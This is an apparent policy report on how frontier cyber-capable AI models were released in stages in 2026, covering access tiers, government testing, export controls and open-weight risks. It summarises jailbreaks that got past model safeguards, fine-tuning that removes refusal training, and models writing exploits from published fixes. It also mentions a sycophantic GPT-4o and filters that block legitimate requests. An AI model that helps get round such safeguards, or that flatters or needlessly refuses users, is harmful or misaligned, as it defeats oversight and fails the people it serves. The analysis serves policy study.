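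An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who the applicant is but not what they do for a living, so Anthropic asks for more evidence before granting Red Team Access. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can submit several weaker pieces of evidence, including a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

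Approved users accept limits on how they use the model. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. By default, users may work only on their own organization's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Such products could let an approved company resell access to people Anthropic had never checked.

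Anthropic also monitors how people use the models. It keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and can narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. On Amazon's Bedrock service, human reviewers can't yet examine requests flagged by automated systems. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers already exempt from data retention, which is a little odd because they are the customers it can monitor least.

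The checks on an applicant's security rely partly on trust. An organization seeking Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks, controls outgoing network traffic and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic can't use software to verify the quality of a background check, but it can enforce some other requirements that way. For example, an organization that goes over its user limit in the developer console loses access in every workspace until it removes someone.

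### From 50 organizations to the public

Anthropic widened access to the Mythos family in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations in Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Any customer |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
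| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Any customer |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Applicants who pass the new verification program |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Any customer |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

(The US government interrupted this sequence in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.)

For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organizations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity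 agency, had reportedly received access.

Anthropic made general access depend on better safeguards. In April it said that it first had to be able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try out new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Starting with a weaker model was sensible because a safeguard that fails there does less damage. But Anthropic didn't announce what test score or error rate would be good enough. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, it wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either.

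Perhaps Anthropic had nearly finished and didn't want to announce a product early. It may also have relaxed part of its requirement, set out in the 2 June post, for safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to leave honest work alone. A week later, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told reporters that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the filters would catch some legitimate requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. So Anthropic seems to have decided that strong but imprecise filters were enough to start with. That decision is reasonable, but nobody could have predicted it from the published requirement.

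Commercial pressure may also have played a part. The release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks about certain subjects in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be collecting answers to train a model to imitate it, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 too weak to complete the most dangerous tasks. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos users.

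Handing a flagged request to Opus 4.8 is less disruptive for the user than refusing it. A student with an innocent question about malware still gets a decent answer, so a false alarm does less harm and Anthropic can set the filter more broadly. The hand-off offers no protection when the filter misses a dangerous request, because Fable answers it with its full ability. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because of problems with the filters.

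Most customers lose little because of the safeguards. Nolan reports that in early data from Anthropic, at least 95 percent of Fable sessions ran without a hand-off. That figure includes people who use the model for tasks unrelated to security, such as spreadsheets, so someone who repairs software for a living could run into the filter far more often. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, a difference that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 also set a record on a broad index of AI capabilities. A company can therefore restrict a model fairly heavily and still sell the best general-purpose one.

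Anthropic's comparison leaves out the more important figure, which is how much hacking ability the filters take away. On the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists a score of 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2. A low score for Fable would have been useful evidence that the filters work, although it would not show how well they hold up against someone trying to get around them.

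### OpenAI's trusted access program

OpenAI started its cybersecurity program in February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. It checked identities automatically at first and later added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access. Any customer can use the main models with the usual safeguards, and approved users get "reduced refusals" on some of them. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as checking code and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and research into new flaws.

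| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
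| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval therefore matters mostly for older models. A defender who wants fewer refusals from the newest models needs Red approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may hold it as an exception.

OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor is vague and could easily favor large companies. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once OpenAI has approved an organization, an administrator still has to turn on access for particular people or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. This extra step keeps the looser safeguards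 out of ordinary work, where nobody needs them and someone using a stolen account could misuse them.

Anthropic and OpenAI now have similar systems. Both reserve offensive work for organizations and restrict what approved users can pass on to customers. The systems differed more at the start. OpenAI took applications from the beginning, while Anthropic chose its partners privately and took six months to open the Mythos models to applicants. OpenAI also offers specialized cyber models, whereas Anthropic's vetted users get the same underlying model as everyone else, with fewer restrictions.

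### How long the head start lasted

The head start is the time between a limited release and the date attackers can get a similar capability. For Mythos Preview, it began on 7 April 2026. Its end is harder to date because attackers could get the capability in several ways.

Attackers could try to get past the safeguards on a public model. Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days, so if attackers could reliably defeat its filters, vetted users had a head start of nine weeks. If the filters held, attackers had to wait for a model without effective safeguards, most likely an open-weight one.

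Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares open-weight and closed models on a cybersecurity index from Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to 16 October. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the same length of time, the head start would end between 7 October and 7 November.

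*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) suggests a much smaller gap. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had an overall score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. A 93-day lag would have ended Mythos Preview's head start on 9 July. But Raschka measured general ability instead of hacking, and counted only closed models that the public could use, so the limited release of Mythos Preview would not have started the count. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day each day until 3 December because no better open-weight model came out.

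The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to carry out dozens of steps in order. AISI warned that these results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The main weakness of using any average lag to estimate the head start is that it may not apply to jumps like these.

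A better approach is to look for the first open-weight model that caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is the earliest candidate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, which puts their release at about 28 August. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison calls for some caution, although Anthropic has little to gain from saying that a free model has caught up with one it charges for.

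The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is the improved successor to Mythos Preview, so open-weight models had very probably reached Mythos Preview's level by the time Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

| Possible end of the head start | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
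|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, if attackers could defeat its filters | 9 June | 63 |
| Raschka's overall lag of 93 days | 9 July | 93 |
| Release of GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August | About 143 |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity lag of six to seven months | 7 October to 7 November | 183 to 214 |
| Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 4 November | 211 |

The best estimate is therefore about five to seven months, assuming nobody regularly defeated the safeguards on Fable or on another company's closed model. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic says the first one without meaningful safeguards arrived in less than three months. Attackers need only one such model, although its early arrival doesn't refute a prediction about many companies.

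Organizations that joined later had less time. The 150 that Anthropic added in June had about 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out and about 155 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Everyone else had to wait for suppliers to release fixes.

### What defenders repaired

Five months would be plenty of time to find software flaws using a model this good. In the first weeks, fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

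Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some companies repaired their products quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

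Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14 percent.

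Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some might have fixed flaws without announcing it. Even if maintainers had fixed twice as many as Anthropic counted, about 72 percent of the 530 would still have been open six weeks after the launch. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic had committed 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source groups. Credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but that balance looks wrong if volunteers' time is what limits repairs.

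A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model identified flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, then built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on a user's computer if the user loaded a web page. Defenders who find thousands of flaws at once therefore have to get thousands of fixes to users quickly, or they may make some attacks easier.

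A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. In October a wave of critical flaws became public, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize, but also thinks that the strain on security teams looks like the system working. Both can be true, because a surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers use them.

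The head start was most useful to companies that maintain their own software, employ people to fix it and can push updates to users. Volunteers with a queue of reports would have benefited from extra months, but probably more from additional help with writing and checking patches.

### Objections to limited release

Two of the eleven launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are computer security companies, and for a time they could use a model that their smaller competitors could not buy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in this business used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on which companies the AI developers give access to.

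Anthropic's criteria partly explain who gets access first. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible, large software and security companies will be near the top of almost any list, so it makes sense to start with them. But that doesn't explain why an AI company should draw up the list. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work, but it still runs the vetting itself, with the government involved only in the highest tier. The published requirements improve on private invitations because a rejected firm can now at least see what it lacked and apply again after seven days.

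Independent researchers have a stronger complaint. They find many flaws that companies miss, but until 6 October only those who maintained open-source software had a way to apply for a Mythos model. That was 182 days after the launch and more than five weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model, became public. The limited release therefore gave the other researchers no head start over attackers, who could download GLM-5.3 before those researchers could apply for Mythos. The researchers could also download GLM-5.3, and they could already apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models.

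Individuals can still apply only for the lowest tier at either company. This is fairly reasonable because an organization has a registration, a reputation and control over its staff, while an individual who can offer only a passport is much harder to assess. Anthropic could narrow the gap by letting individuals with a public record of responsibly reporting flaws apply for the middle tier. It already accepts similar evidence from firms.

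Restricting access to a model is also good advertising, because calling it too dangerous for the public suggests that it is very capable. People made the same complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, but outsiders could check more of the claim about Mythos Preview. AISI ranked the model's jump in hacking ability among the largest it had seen, and Mozilla had real flaws to repair. Anthropic's prices also fell as access widened. Glasswing members were to pay $125 per million tokens (pieces of text) that Mythos Preview wrote once their credits ran out, while Mythos 5 cost $50 and Mythos 5.2 costs $40. Anthropic may still have had a marketing motive, but that would not make its warning false.

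Access given to vetted users can leak to other people, and the risk grows with every organization that joins. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, and it can't know all their employees. A leak of access would do less damage than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off a compromised account. However, it can't take back an exploit that the account has already produced.

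Access keys are an obvious target for thieves, since a program can use one without a person logging in. Until 15 December, Anthropic lets Defense Access users have keys that last up to seven days, so a thief could use a stolen key for up to a week. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw.

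## Government testing and approval before release

In April 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government had forced two newer Anthropic models offline and was approving OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. No law required government approval of AI models, and the White House maintained that release decisions belonged to the companies.

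### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government systems and other important networks against hackers. Section 3, which covers new models, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

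The tests measure how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

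Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. A developer that used all 30 days and then gave its partners a month of access would release the model to the public after about 60 days. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

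Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. But under section 3(c) of the final order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This stops agencies from using section 3 to require a license, but doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws.

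The voluntary part has limits too. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and may not be told the results. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that being labeled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". The label creates no duties under the order, but customers or other agencies could treat it as a warning.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

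Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent it an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

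The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

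If that is right, Amazon had found a hole in the filter but no dangerous ability that the public didn't already have. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known something it did not put in the letter. The US government, the UK's AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this testing gave Anthropic no assurance that the release would stand.

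Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government could have the power to block a model, but wanted Congress to put that power into law, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first; the government could check a list of 100 organizations but not the general public.

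Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export the models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The United States had in effect required a license for two AI models for 18 days. The requirement began ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

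In return, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, lend staff to government testers and provide computing power for their research. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Because of that risk, the company's cooperation was only partly voluntary.

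### GPT-5.6 and the twenty companies

The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

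OpenAI complied on 26 June and opened a preview to around 20 companies, which it did not name. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The administration was concerned about security and had not yet finished the framework the June order called for. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration also believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and placed it below the Critical threshold in its own safety framework.

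OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". It objected that government-controlled access kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. That objection is fair for a model with mostly ordinary uses, but weaker against a two-week delay, especially since OpenAI itself limits some models to approved defenders.

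During the preview, government specialists ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His statement is the best evidence that the review accomplished something, but outsiders can't tell whether the model became safer without knowing what changed.

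Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the end of the restrictions as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. This may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, so it would have been hard to treat the request as optional.

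| Model | First outside users, 2026 | What the government did | General access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Any customer, 9 June | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw it | Back on 1 July with a stricter classifier |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners, 9 June | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June, then allowed about 100 organizations on 26 June | Never; Anthropic kept it for vetted users |
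| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies, 26 June | Requested the limit, approved the customers and ran further tests | 9 July, after changes that OpenAI did not specify |

### Rules that only some companies have read

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Other developers didn't know which models the framework covered or how to become a trusted partner, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

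Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But the framework is not classified, and publishing its procedures, such as how long a review takes or how officials choose partners, would give an attacker very little.

The secrecy also favors companies that took part in the discussions, because a small developer can't plan a launch around rules it hasn't read or argue that an official has misapplied them. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Fortune (2026) that they worried the rules could entrench the largest firms and their closed models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

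On 29 September, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the same event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This gives another part of the intelligence community a prominent role in AI policy.

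### What the testing bodies can do

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its current name follows an order of 29 September in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

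NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Before a release, a developer gives the testers access to the model and sometimes to its safeguards. The testers measure what the model can do, try to get past the protections and tell the developer what they found, so it can fix problems before launch. Britain's AISI does similar work, sometimes jointly with the American center.

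Neither body can block a release. Both depend on developers for access, and AISI is a research organization without a regulator's powers. They influence a release by persuading the developer or by informing an official who has other powers.

In June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, ordered the suspension. The department's expertise in judging models was in a different office, CAISI. CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the department would have done better to consult them before ordering the suspension or, if it did consult them, to give their assessment more weight.

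The American center also has trouble keeping leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study to recommend what further authority and funding the center should have. Funding may be more urgent than authority, because a larger role in releases would require many more people who can test a frontier model quickly.

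### Laws that leave the decision to the company

Existing laws in California and New York mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

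Under both laws, the company still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the prospect of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more. Disclosure also comes too late to help much if a model turns out to be dangerous within days. But disclosure causes little delay and doesn't let officials choose a company's customers.

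The European Union's code of practice also leaves the initial decision to the developer. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models assess the risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office, but they don't need its permission to launch.

The AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act against a model after release, as the Commerce Department did in June, but it would do so under a published law written for AI.

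### Bills that would require approval

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. The most direct, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

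Requiring approval is stricter than allowing a regulator to block a model. An understaffed regulator delays every release if its approval is mandatory, but lets dangerous models through if it only has the power to block. A fixed deadline would help with the delays, but only if the regulator could extend it when tests turned up something serious.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months from June to November 2026. By the time the regulator began work, models would be quite different from the ones Congress had in mind, so the law would have to let the regulator update its tests without going back to Congress each time.

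### Whether officials would decide better

The main argument for government review is that companies evaluate their own models. In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds, and the company had the final say. An official with no sales at stake could be more willing to delay a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should accept high-stakes AI outputs only with verifiable evidence, not on faith in institutions. A government that takes a model offline ought to provide verifiable evidence too.

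Officials have interests of their own. The NSA hacks foreign targets as well as defending American systems, and under the June order it helps decide which models the government should see early. For up to 30 days, the government could have a powerful hacking tool that the defenders of hospitals and banks don't yet have. The order directs agencies to improve defenses, and the government could spend the month repairing important systems, but the public has no way to check how the agencies use the time.

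The government's access to secret information is a more distinctive advantage. Intelligence agencies may know which networks a hostile state has entered, or which flaws it is trying to exploit, and a company's testers usually won't. That knowledge could change a release decision. The Fable 5 case doesn't demonstrate this advantage, since the only public evidence came from Amazon's researchers. The government would need to brief some company staff who have security clearances, because the company can't fix a problem it isn't allowed to know about.

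Delaying the release of a model, even a dangerous one, leaves defenders less time to use it before competitors catch up. Open-weight models probably caught up with Mythos Preview about five to seven months after its limited release. If a similar model spent 30 days with the government first, and its competitors advanced at the same pace, defenders outside government would lose between a seventh and a fifth of their head start. The delay seems worthwhile if testers find a serious fault or agencies use the month to repair systems that many people depend on. A routine month-long wait for every covered model would be harder to justify.

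Favoritism and political pressure worry critics more, and the events of June support their concern. Nobody outside the process knows why those 20 companies got GPT-5.6 first. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public when the government shut down its newest models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce". There is no proof that officials acted for political reasons, and the request to OpenAI suggests that they weren't only targeting Anthropic. But a company that has lost its main product on a Friday evening, without a detailed explanation, has a strong reason to avoid criticizing the officials who can shut it down again.

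Independent review could still work with tighter rules. Officials could give the company written reasons, classified if necessary, and a court could review them quickly. The regulator could publish its criteria for choosing early users and name those users afterwards. A law would also need to allow emergency action, because three days is a long time if a public model is helping people attack a power grid. The June directive would have been much easier to defend if it had been set to expire after a few days unless the government's own testers confirmed the danger.

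## Releasing model weights openly

Publishing the weights is the one stage of a release that a company can't reverse. It can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, even if the government orders it to, so a problem missed in review remains as long as anyone keeps a copy. When the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off because its customers had never held the weights.

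### What the developer gives up

The developer cannot monitor someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, that person can often remove the safeguards too, with moderate effort.

Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, because many people run them through a hosting company, which can log requests and cut off customers. The largest models are too big for a desktop computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, and would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. But an attacker can avoid monitoring by choosing a host that doesn't check how its customers use the model, or by renting servers and running the model privately.

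Refusal training changes a model's weights, so further training can undo it. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Most attackers therefore don't need to know how to retrain a model, because they can download an altered one.

The developer also loses the ability to fix its mistakes for every user. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone on ChatGPT in about a day, but a developer that has released its weights can only offer a corrected file, and people who prefer the faulty one will keep it.

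A release review of an open-weight model needs to measure what the model can do after an attacker modifies it. Developers have often reported how reliably their open-weight models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. In their tests, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, it beat the approximate expert score of 20 percent.

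### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to learn whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

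The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far below the threshold for that risk.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

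| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors, with a web browser | 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with a terminal and a web browser |
| Tests | Four from OpenAI and four from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Professional-level competition challenges and five simulated networks |
| Main comparison models | The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed o3 | o3 |
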